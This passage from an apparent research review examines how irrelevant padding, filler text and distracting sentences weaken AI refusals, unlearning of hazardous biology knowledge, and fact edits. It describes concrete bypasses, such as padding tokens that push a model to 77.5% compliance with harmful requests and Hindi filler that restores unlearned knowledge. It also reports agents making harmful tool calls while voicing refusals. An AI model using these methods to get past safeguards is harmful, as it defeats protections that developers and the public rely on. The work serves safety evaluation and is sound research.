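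The view that examples act as a temporary fine-tune is more compatible with padding having an effect, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals. In Kaplan's tests, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points after training on correct medical advice. If a long harmless passage affects a model even slightly as such training does, it could weaken a safeguard without containing any evidence against it.

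## The view that long or unusual inputs degrade everything

Irrelevant context may weaken narrow interventions because it makes a language model worse at everything. A model that handles a long prompt poorly makes mistakes in arithmetic, fails to follow instructions and misjudges dangerous requests, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. If general degradation is the cause, the weakening of these interventions needs no separate explanation.

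This fourth explanation can be tested with the retained effect. Let A(c) be the model's score, above chance, on some ability that the intervention did not target. If padding harms everything equally, the intervention should keep about the same share of its effect as the ability keeps of its score:

R(c) ≈ A(c) / A(no context)

If irrelevant context halves both an intervention's effect and the model's score on the ability, the result fits the view. If the intervention weakens but the ability stays intact, something about the intervention must be especially fragile.

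### Losses on ordinary tasks

Padding can harm abilities that no narrow intervention has altered. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word from prompts of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. Blank space also caused errors. In one example, 25,000 spaces separated a short algebra problem from the question about it. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

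The model keeps its underlying ability in such cases. With 26,000 tokens of padding, a Mistral model solved maths problems with 35.5% accuracy. When it first recited each problem and then solved it in a new, short prompt, its accuracy rose to 66.7%, close to its score without padding.

How much a model loses depends heavily on the task. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy fell by 7% on school maths problems but by 48% on adding three numbers from a list. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the same additions at any length. The type of filler matters too. Blank space lowered a small Qwen model's score on a general-knowledge exam by 23 points, while Liu found that the same length of neutral filler lowered it by only 1.6 points.

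Newer models also differ in how much long inputs degrade them. *Context Rot*, a report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares scores on a test that hides eight similar requests in a long text. Near one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. Models can confuse the similar requests with one another, so the test doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

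General degradation therefore has no single rate. A safety fine-tune that lost a quarter of its effect would seem fragile compared with Llama's school maths but robust compared with Llama's addition. The fairest control is an ability that closely resembles the trained behaviour, measured in the same model with the same padding.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues came close to this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models use simulated tools, such as a search engine, to carry out multi-step tasks. Some tasks are harmful, in categories such as fraud and disinformation, and others are benign. A rubric scores how much of each task the model completes, and another language model judges whether it refused. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, because every model they tested could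 do these tasks when no padding was added.

They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens where the model's context window allowed it, and tried 800,000 with GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows the results of putting random tokens after the task.

| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
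| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then rose near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The paper gives conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate. The abstract reports a fall to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Refusals fell in either case, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

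Grok refused less often but did not become more harmful, because its scores on harmful and benign tasks both collapsed as the input grew from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model that can no longer do benign tasks is unlikely to complete harmful ones, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano completed about a third as much of the harmful tasks as it did without padding. Lost ability and extra refusals both seem to have contributed. Without padding, the model attempted 95% of harmful tasks and scored 80% on benign ones, which suggests a harm score of about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. With padding, the same calculation gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, also about a third as much, though it ignores the credit a model can earn before refusing partway through. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000 while its ability kept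 falling, so more padding did not steadily make it more cautious.

DeepSeek's results fit the view less well. Its scores on harmful tasks rose slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, which the researchers attribute to the small dip in refusals. If padding made the model worse at everything, those scores should not have risen.

### The kind and position of padding

The content of the padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks. Fiction did the least damage, followed by Wikipedia articles related to the task, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Unusual input could explain why random tokens did more damage than fiction. The descriptions of other tasks also made the request less clear, even though the prompt told the model to ignore them. Grok's scores showed no clear order across the types of padding.

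For both models, random padding lowered scores faster when it came after the task than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the reason is the distance between the instructions and the work. An agent has to refer back to its instructions at every step, and padding after the task can put them 200,000 tokens away, a gap that is rare in training. Padding before the task leaves them close.

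Padding after the task did more harm than padding before it, even though it cannot change the stored representations of the task, so changes to those representations are probably not the main problem. The changed template tokens may still matter, and ending a message with thousands of random tokens may make the user's request unclear.

However, distance cannot be the only cause of such losses. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, accuracy fell by up to 20% when 30,000 spaces preceded the problem, even though the whole problem was kept together at the end.

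### Confusion counted as refusal

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that safety training did not cause all of the extra refusals. A model that can't interpret a prompt may respond that it cannot help, and a judge may count that response as a refusal. The algebra example shows how this can happen with a harmless question.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety also look similar inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired each question that models declined with a closely matched one they would answer. Moving from the answerable question to the declined one shifted the models' activations in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). A classifier trained only on safety refusals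 recognised knowledge-based refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. The two kinds separated more clearly in later layers. The paper did not test padding, but its results make it plausible that confusion could trigger a refusal through some of the same internal signals as danger.

The timing of refusals might help to distinguish a weakened safeguard from general degradation. In the AgentHarm tests, a small share of refusals came after the model had already used a tool, and this share grew with longer contexts, especially in Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues think that long contexts may delay the model's recognition of harm. That would be a weakness in the safeguard, because the model may already have done damage by the time it refuses.

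*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same ambiguity in agents that operate phones. It presents models with 700 risky moments, such as a payment screen that appears while the user is trying to download a song, and counts how often they act safely, act unsafely or do nothing useful.

| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
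|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM avoided harm 90.5% of the time, mostly by doing nothing useful, so it looks almost as safe as Claude if only the rate of unsafe actions is counted. Failures to do anything useful became more common when the researchers removed the image of the screen. Padding might similarly make a text model less able to act.

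A model that is harmless only because it lacks ability can become harmful when it improves. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the rate of failure through lack of ability fell from 26.1% with DeepSeek-V3 to 13.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2, while the rate of harm rose from 72.4% to 79.6%.

Other recent benchmarks add benign versions of their harmful tasks. In *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), models completed 82.8% of matched benign tasks, so inability probably explains only a minority of the cases in which they did no harm. When models made a substantive tool call, 8.6% of the time it was a harmful call accompanied by a refusal or an objection. A judge that reads only the text would miss these harmful calls. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) points out that a model may fail a benign task by refusing unnecessarily, so failure doesn't always show inability. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which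 tests agents on long tasks, uses a separate judge to distinguish needless refusals from justified ones.

A padded test could measure the difference between refusal rates on harmful and benign tasks. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful tasks and 5% of benign ones, a difference of 75 points. With padding, it still refuses 80% of harmful tasks but now also refuses 60% of benign ones. The harmful-task rate alone would suggest that the safeguard was intact, but the difference has fallen to 20 points, so the model has lost most of its ability to tell the two apart.

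### Unmasked padding tokens

Padding tokens, which fill out the shorter prompts in a batch, are an extreme test of unusual input when left unmasked. Himelstein and colleagues put up to 128 of them in front of prompts to ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

Internal activations changed most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, whose answers also became much worse. With eight tokens, Llama 2 7B gave an empty reply when asked whether it was human, and with 16 or more it produced nonsense.

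Social bias did not consistently increase with the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, bias about age decreased. In questions without enough information to answer, bias about physical appearance increased up to 16 tokens and then decreased.

The safety result is the hardest to reconcile with general degradation. With fewer than 32 of these tokens, Llama 3.1 8B refused most of 200 harmful requests, but with 128 tokens it complied with 77.5% of them. It was not among the models whose answers deteriorated badly, and complying with a request requires a coherent reply, so the safeguard failed while much of the model's general ability remained. The quality measures were crude comparisons with reference texts by wording and meaning, so they could have missed a moderate decline. The coverage view easily explains the result, because no refusal in the model's training came after such tokens.

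### Long-context safety benchmarks

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models that answer safely on short prompts do not necessarily do so on long ones. It tested 16 models on requests that came with documents averaging about 5,000 words, and most gave safe answers less than 55% of the time. Unsafe answers were more likely when the documents were longer or related to the request. Much of this text is part of the task, though, so the low scores do not show the effect of padding alone.

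A separate paper with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), found that combining short safety examples with general training on long inputs did not produce safe behaviour in long contexts. This combination should have worked if, as the general view suggests, safeguards fail only because a model handles long inputs badly. Training on long safety examples did produce safe behaviour, without reducing the models' general abilities. This supports the coverage view, since what helped was training on the safe behaviour in long contexts.

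In Fu and colleagues' tests, published in February 2026, the models did much better when the harmful request was explicit. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no fully harmful responses, even with 64,000 tokens of unrelated book text. The researchers also gave GPT-OSS 20B benign versions of the requests. When they added 64,000 tokens of text, its accuracy on the benign versions fell from 95% to 75%, but its rate of safe responses to the harmful ones fell only from 100% to 99%. Its safeguard therefore held up better than its general ability. Since the model could still do most of the benign tasks, inability can't explain why it completed almost none of the harmful ones.

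Developers' own tests may not reveal such differences. xAI (2026) describes the refusal test in its Grok 4.20 model card as a set of single-turn requests. A single request can be long, but this format leaves out the earlier conversation and tool results that build up when an agent works on a task.

### Do safeguards and other abilities decline together?

The studies with a suitable comparison give mixed results.

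| Study and model | Change in the comparison ability | Change in the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano | Benign score halved | Refusals rose, possibly from confusion |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B | Accuracy on benign requests fell by 20 points | Safe responses fell by 1 point |
| Himelstein and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | No severe loss of answer quality | Went from mostly refusing to 77.5% compliance |
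| Chen and colleagues, 15 guardrails | Recall of safe samples fell by 1.3 points | Recall of unsafe samples fell by 50 points |

The losses in the two columns differ in every case, whereas they should be similar if padding harmed everything equally. The guardrail comparison is the weakest evidence against general degradation, because a degraded guardrail that defaulted to "safe" would show the same pattern. General degradation may explain part of the guardrail's failures, since unsafe recall also fell when Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text.

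None of these studies gave the same padding to a version of the model without the safeguard, so none measured how much of the safeguard's effect remained. The comparison abilities substitute for that control, and at best they show whether the model can still do the task. They can't show how the model would have responded to the harmful request without the safeguard.

Someone who holds this view could accept that some abilities are more fragile than others, just as Llama lost more accuracy on addition than on school maths. Newly trained behaviours might fail first because the model has been trained on them less. But accepting this means giving up the claim that interventions have no special weakness, and it still doesn't settle why they are fragile, which any of the other three explanations could account for.

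General degradation remains the simplest explanation for failures on benign tasks, including those of the two agents that broke down with long padding. It also explains why a harmful task may fail without any refusal. It is a much weaker explanation when padding improves a model's answers. Tülu 3 wrongly rejected fewer true facts when unrelated conversation came first, whereas a degraded model should make more errors. The return of suppressed knowledge is even harder to explain this way. An unlearned model that answers biology questions correctly only after someone adds Hindi filler has to understand the question, recall the fact and choose the right option, and general degradation should make each of these harder.

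## Whether unlearned knowledge was removed or only hidden

If an unlearned model answers hazardous biology questions once someone adds irrelevant text, the knowledge must still be in its weights, because the added text contains no biology. Unlearning would then have only blocked access to that knowledge on familiar prompts, which would defeat its main purpose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard than refusal, since a model without hazardous knowledge can't reveal it even when someone gets past its refusals.

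Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. They consider facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. The process fully removes the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights after unlearning should hold no clue to which year is right. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so researchers look for ways to bring the knowledge back.

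### How RMU and ELM suppress knowledge

RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction. It computes the forget loss at one chosen layer:

L(forget) = the average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

Here M(t) is the tuned model's vector for token t, u is the random direction shared by all tokens, and c sets the size of the target. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as highly sensitive to keywords and almost like a switch. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, the vectors of all later tokens in the prompt are distorted. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk", which makes the model's replies incoherent.

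Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced, works on the next-token probabilities. The original model processes each hazardous text three times: without a label, with a label that attributes the text to an expert, and with one that attributes it to a novice. The tuned model then learns to match

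P(target) ∝ P(no label) × (P(novice) / P(expert))^η

The method lowers the probability of tokens that an expert would be more likely to write than a novice. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, so a token that is just 1% more likely with the expert label than with the novice label loses over 99% of its weight. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text, and a third keeps smaller models fluent when asked about the erased topic.

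ELM makes these changes with rank-4 LoRA corrections, applied to layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. ELM and RMU both produce activations of unusual size in the early layers. The sizes return to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stay disrupted with RMU. Neither method edits the later layers, so they may be able to use the knowledge as before if something stops the early change from taking effect.

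### Eight methods and three fillers

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put the WMDP biology questions to each model in many forms, including as poems, in other languages, without technical terms, and after filler in English, Latin or Hindi. They took three measurements:

- Output accuracy counts the letter that the model writes as its answer.
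- Logit accuracy counts the option letter with the highest raw score, even if the model writes something else.
- Probe accuracy shows whether a small classifier can read the correct answer from the residual stream at a given layer.

On a benchmark of 1,273 biology questions, the untuned Zephyr model answered 66.5% correctly, and the ELM version about 30%. Putting Hindi filler in front of the questions raised the ELM version's score to 57.3%, and with this many questions, luck cannot explain the rise. Logit accuracy was almost the same, at 57.1%, and probe accuracy rose as well. English and Latin filler each raised output accuracy to about 39%.

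The Hindi filler had a large effect on all five ELM models tested, with logit accuracies between 47% and 59%. It had no comparable effect on any other method. The table shows logit accuracy for eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, along with their scores on a 100-question general knowledge test.

| Method | General knowledge | Biology, clean prompt | Biology, Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|
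| ELM | 58.1% | 32.5% | 54.7% |
| PullBack & proJect | 61.2% | 32.3% | 32.2% |
| Representation Rerouting | 58.5% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| RMU | 53.3% | 27.3% | 27.6% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 50.1% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 49.6% | 27.1% | 31.0% |
| Gradient Difference | 45.6% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Representation Noising | 37.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% |

On clean prompts, ELM seems to stop the model from retrieving the answer, not just from stating it. Gandikota and colleagues had already run probes on these prompts and found near-random accuracy at every layer, so the answer was not in the residual stream. With Hindi filler added, the model did seem to retrieve it.

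### How much of the suppression remained

On clean prompts, ELM lowered Zephyr's score from 66.5 to 30, a drop of 36.5 points. With Hindi filler, the ELM model scored 57.3. If Hindi filler does not affect the untuned model, that is a drop of 9.2 points, about a quarter of the drop on clean prompts. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the drop remained with English or Latin filler.

The assumption about the untuned model is unconfirmed. Jang and colleagues ran probes on that model with the filler, but their accuracy tables cover only unlearned models. The estimate of the retained effect depends considerably on the untuned model's missing accuracy figure.

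| Untuned model's score with Hindi filler (hypothetical) | Remaining suppression | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.7 points | 0.35 |
| 66.5% (no change) | 9.2 points | 0.25 |
| 62% | 4.7 points | 0.13 |
| 57.3% | 0 points | 0 |

Irrelevant text usually lowers scores or leaves them unchanged, so the true figure for Zephyr is probably a quarter or less. The missing control affects only this estimate, because the ELM model gave correct answers that it had failed to give before, whatever the untuned model would have scored.

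Other ELM models kept more of the suppression. Measured against the untuned scores that Gandikota and colleagues report, the retained effect is about 0.33 for Llama 3 8B, 0.46 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.53 for Mistral. These figures are rough because the two groups measured the models separately, and their scores for untuned Zephyr differ by two points.

### Why Hindi filler might work better

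Jang and colleagues did not test why the Hindi filler recovered so much more than the other two. At least three explanations are possible, all untested.

The first is tokenization, which they suggest as a subject for future work. Tokenizers built mainly from English text split Hindi into many small pieces, which may disturb the suppression more than ordinary English words do. The Hindi filler had only slightly more characters than the English one, but nearly twice as many as the Latin one. It probably had many more tokens than either, so the cause could be length instead of script. A quirk of one tokenizer is unlikely to be the cause, because the Hindi filler worked on both Mistral and Llama 3, which split text differently.

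Another possible explanation is the language of the unlearning data. Gandikota and colleagues trained ELM on hazardous texts of at most 700 characters and note that they evaluated it only in English. Suppression learned from short English passages might not apply in a Hindi context. But when Jang and colleagues translated the questions themselves into Hindi, the ELM version of Zephyr scored only about 29%. Either the suppression carries over to Hindi, or Zephyr answers biology questions poorly in Hindi even without unlearning. Zephyr's score on the translated questions before unlearning would show which.

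The third is distance in activation space. How a model recalls facts depends on how it represents the words of the question, and text before the question changes that representation. Hindi filler may move it further than English filler does from the region where the ELM model learned to suppress answers. This version of the coverage view predicts that fillers that shift the untuned model's activations more will also recover more knowledge.

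Dilution is a less likely cause, because a model has to attend to a question to answer it correctly. To separate the three possible causes, a researcher could write fillers with the same meaning and number of tokens in several languages, including Hindi spelled in Latin letters, and give them all to both the untuned and the unlearned model.

### Another reading of the robust methods

Seven of the eight methods resisted the filler, but that doesn't show that they removed the knowledge, because some may have resisted only by damaging the model. Jang and colleagues report that TAR, Gradient Difference, Representation Noising and RMU with latent adversarial training all lost general ability. A model that has become worse at answering questions will score badly on biology with any filler. Jang and colleagues place plain RMU among the methods that preserved general ability, but in the Llama comparison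 it scored only three points higher than RMU with latent adversarial training, a small gap on a test of 100 questions. The evidence for targeted suppression is stronger for PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting, which resisted the filler and scored about as well as ELM or better on general knowledge.

In the Zephyr version of RMU, only about 40% of answers were a valid option letter. Those answers were right about 40% of the time, well above chance, while logit accuracy on the other questions was close to 25%. RMU's average of about 30% therefore combines two groups of questions. One explanation is the switch that Łucki and colleagues describe, in which keywords in a question make the model produce nonsense, but the model can otherwise still use some of its knowledge. This would also explain why filler had so little effect, since adding it doesn't remove the keywords from the question.

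Incoherent output can look like successful unlearning on other measures too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that wrote incoherent sentences after gradient ascent, a method that reverses ordinary training on the data to be forgotten. Their scores on a standard forgetting metric fell almost to zero, which would normally indicate success.

### Earlier tests of hidden knowledge

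Jang and colleagues took their rephrasing tests from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which applied them to RMU and an older method called LLMU. The largest relative gain was on cybersecurity questions, where translation raised an LLMU model's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The reported figures imply that the model gave a valid answer to about 2% of the questions before translation and 38% afterwards. When it answered, it was right about as often as the untuned model. The knowledge was there, but translation mainly made the model answer in the required form more often. For RMU on the biology questions, translation doubled Zephyr's accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%, but accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 32%. Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many of the recoveries reported in earlier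 work.

Fine-tuning gave much clearer evidence. Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models on ordinary web text, and the score of Zephyr's RMU version on the biology questions rose to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning teaches a model to filter out harmful questions and leaves the information in place.

Łucki and colleagues needed far less training. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain data, which by design excludes the hazardous material, raised their RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. They also used an automated search to find text that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9% when placed before the questions, without changing the weights. RMU's resistance to ordinary filler therefore doesn't extend to all added text.

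Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned a model unlearned with ELM on the original hazardous texts. It recovered much less of the unlearned knowledge than a model unlearned with RMU had.

| Test on Zephyr, biology questions | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | about 30% | about 30% |
| Hindi filler | about 30% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 61.6%, after ten harmless examples | 42.2%, after the hazardous texts |

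The fine-tuning tests used different data and settings, so the results in the last row are only roughly comparable. Still, RMU held up against filler and failed after a little fine-tuning, while ELM did roughly the reverse. Either test alone would have made one of the two methods look robust.

### Recovery without reteaching

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model and so may misjudge how well the unlearning worked. Fine-tuning may put new knowledge into a model, so this is a reasonable concern about tests such as the one in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, where Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning by training on public medical articles.

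Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem. They chose facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Because the retraining questions gave no clues to the test questions, any answers the model recovered must have stayed in its weights. For RMU and two other methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning, as long as the unlearning had left other abilities mostly intact.

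Filler avoids the objection more simply, because it involves no training and contains no biology. It is also a milder test than most of the methods Łucki and colleagues used, which required access to the model's weights and activations. Anyone who can type a prompt can add filler, and a user might do so by accident when asking an English question about a Hindi document.

### Why a failed recovery is weak evidence of removal

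A single successful recovery shows that knowledge was still in the weights, while a failed attempt shows only that the particular method didn't reach it. Research on RMU illustrates this. Li, Pan and colleagues ran probes on models unlearned with CUT, a close relative of RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method did not merely hide the information. In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai removed RMU's junk direction from the activations and recovered much of the knowledge, but not all of it. They inferred that RMU also had a deeper mechanism that kept the rest inaccessible. Łucki and colleagues then removed a separate direction at each layer and reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score, so the earlier incomplete recovery was at least partly due to the limits of the method used.

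A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge was removed. As Deeb and Roger point out, a probe reads activations, and a model can store a fact in its weights without activating it on a given prompt. With ELM, for example, probes failed on the clean questions but succeeded when the same questions came after Hindi filler.

An unlearning method that survived many different tests would deserve more confidence than one that had passed only a multiple-choice exam, though neither result would prove that the knowledge was removed. Hidden knowledge may still be hard to reach, so the practical value of unlearning depends on how much effort recovery takes. For ELM, adding one irrelevant passage was enough.

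### Unlearning research since 2025

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term shallow unlearning alignment for training that hides knowledge without removing it. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of an unlearned answer, before and after unlearning. Most methods left many of the neurons that support the answer largely intact and strengthened others that oppose it, whereas proper removal should weaken the supporting neurons. The opposition could plausibly fail in an unfamiliar context, but the study tested retraining, not padding.

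SSIUU adds a penalty that stops influences opposing the unwanted knowledge from growing, so that training has to reduce the influences supporting it. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to unlearn facts about celebrities until its accuracy on them was zero, then retrained on a tenth of them. Accuracy on the rest rose to 52.6% with RMU and 14.8% with SSIUU. After retraining on unrelated instructions instead, it was 14.3% with RMU and 13.3% with SSIUU, so SSIUU's advantage nearly vanished in this milder test.

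The opposition is apparently not ordinary refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post comparing six unlearned models, reports a clean internal direction for refusal in only one.

Newer methods also train models directly to resist recovery of deleted knowledge, which brings back the problem of damaged models. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model may resist relearning because it has become worse at learning anything. They therefore also measure how well it learns new tasks. When they added their method to existing ones, relearning after training on some of the deleted facts fell by an average of 30.4 points, and accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. An equivalent check for padding would test whether the model can still answer harmless questions padded with the same filler.

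Multiple-choice accuracy remains a common measure of forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare a new method with RMU on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. The ELM models also scored close to chance on the biology questions without filler.

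## Whether edited facts survive preceding text

Unlike unlearning, which only has to suppress an answer, a fact edit also has to supply a new one. The model should give that new answer wherever the subject comes up, including late in a long conversation. Most of the evidence on whether edits survive preceding text concerns locate-and-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which choose a place in the network and rewrite the weights there.

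### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME treats one MLP matrix W as a lookup table, in which a key k retrieves the value Wk. To link the subject's key k* to a new value v*, Meng and colleagues set

W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text and limits the damage to other stored facts. With this update, k* retrieves exactly v*. The search for v* puts several random openings before the prompt and penalises changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a".

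In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to spread edits over six layers of GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts correctly, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied one fact at a time. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new key to retrieve the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best least-squares fit.

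### What preceding text does to the key

ROME's formula shows what happens when text before the name changes the key from k* to some other k. The edited layer then returns

W(new)k = Wk + s · (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The layer therefore adds only a fraction s of the intended correction. This may still be enough, depending on how far the edit overshot.

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured a normalised similarity of this kind in Llama 2. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text reduced it from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Real padding can therefore weaken an edit at its source, by very different amounts for different facts. Rewording the subject's name had a larger effect, generally reducing the similarity to below 0.4.

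The old fact also remains in the weights. Yan and colleagues show that, under the lookup-table model, an edit adds a new value that counteracts the old one rather than replacing it. If the model retrieves less of the new value, it can return to the old answer. Keys for different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, already overlap, so an edit that responded to a wider range of keys would risk changing both men's sport. Yan and colleagues instead train a separate module to produce more stable keys, which raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points.

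Preceding text can also bring back the old answer without going through the subject's key. Suppose a model is edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon, and the prompt mentions the iPhone before asking where he works. Attention can carry the iPhone's association with Apple directly to the end of the prompt. In an example from Park and colleagues, "iPhone" received the most attention, and "Apple" gradually became the prediction in the later layers.

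### Distracting sentences

Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED to test edits against such distractors. It covers 21,782 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues made for testing editors. The prefixes come from a three-step process:

1. Collect the entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer.
2. Take the ten that occur least often across the dataset, then keep the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer they came from.
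3. Have GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around each one, without naming the subject or either answer.

An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. This is much stricter than the usual test, which requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old. MEND, an older editor, scored 51.5% on the usual test and 1.8% on the stricter one.

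The table shows success after 1,000 edits, with and without a preceding sentence linked to the old answer. Park and colleagues also gave these prefixes to the unedited models, so the retained effect can be calculated properly.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B, clean | Llama 3 8B, with prefix | Retained effect | Mistral 7B, clean | Mistral 7B, with prefix | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 0.80 | 86.5% | 71.0% | 0.82 |
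| JEEP | 73.5% | 56.0% | 0.76 | 73.7% | 35.1% | 0.47 |
| PMET | 79.1% | 57.6% | 0.73 | 81.6% | 56.7% | 0.69 |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 90.5% | 0.96 | 83.1% | 74.3% | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 73.7% | 63.7% | 0.87 | 55.3% | 36.9% | 0.66 |

EMMET looks the most robust, but it wrecked the models. Llama's average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4.

Sentences that named the old answer outright did more harm, cutting MEMIT's success on Llama to 46.4%. Sentences that named the new answer raised it to 93.6%, but the unedited model also gave the new answer 40.1% of the time after those sentences. The edit itself therefore added 53.5 percentage points, compared with 89.6 on clean prompts, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

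These losses fit the Bayesian view better than dilution or general degradation, because a sentence about basketball's governing body is some evidence that the next sentence concerns basketball. The other two explanations are unlikely because a single short sentence takes little attention from the request.

### Unrelated text

The same experiments suggest that unrelated text does less harm. When Park and colleagues built the prefixes from common entities linked to the old answer, such as "English" or "United States of America", MEMIT's success rate on Llama was 88.0%, close to the 90.9% on clean prompts. With rare, distinctive entities, its success rate was 72.7%.

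They also tested random words and random sentences, but scored only the first 10 tokens of the reply. These figures can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Prefix, MEMIT on Llama 3 8B | Plain text | Prefix in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence linked to the old answer | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Same, with a random word in place of the linked one | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

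They report no clean-prompt score for this measure, so the exact drop caused by random sentences is unknown. In plain text it can be at most 7.6 points, because the maximum score is 100%. JEEP, by contrast, scored 62.6% after linked sentences and 64.0% after random ones, so the content of the prefix hardly affected its score.

Prefixes reduced edit success more when they were in the user's turn. Park and colleagues speculate that models give more weight to what users write. But this condition also added the chat template, and success fell by five points even with random sentences, so the template may account for part of the drop.

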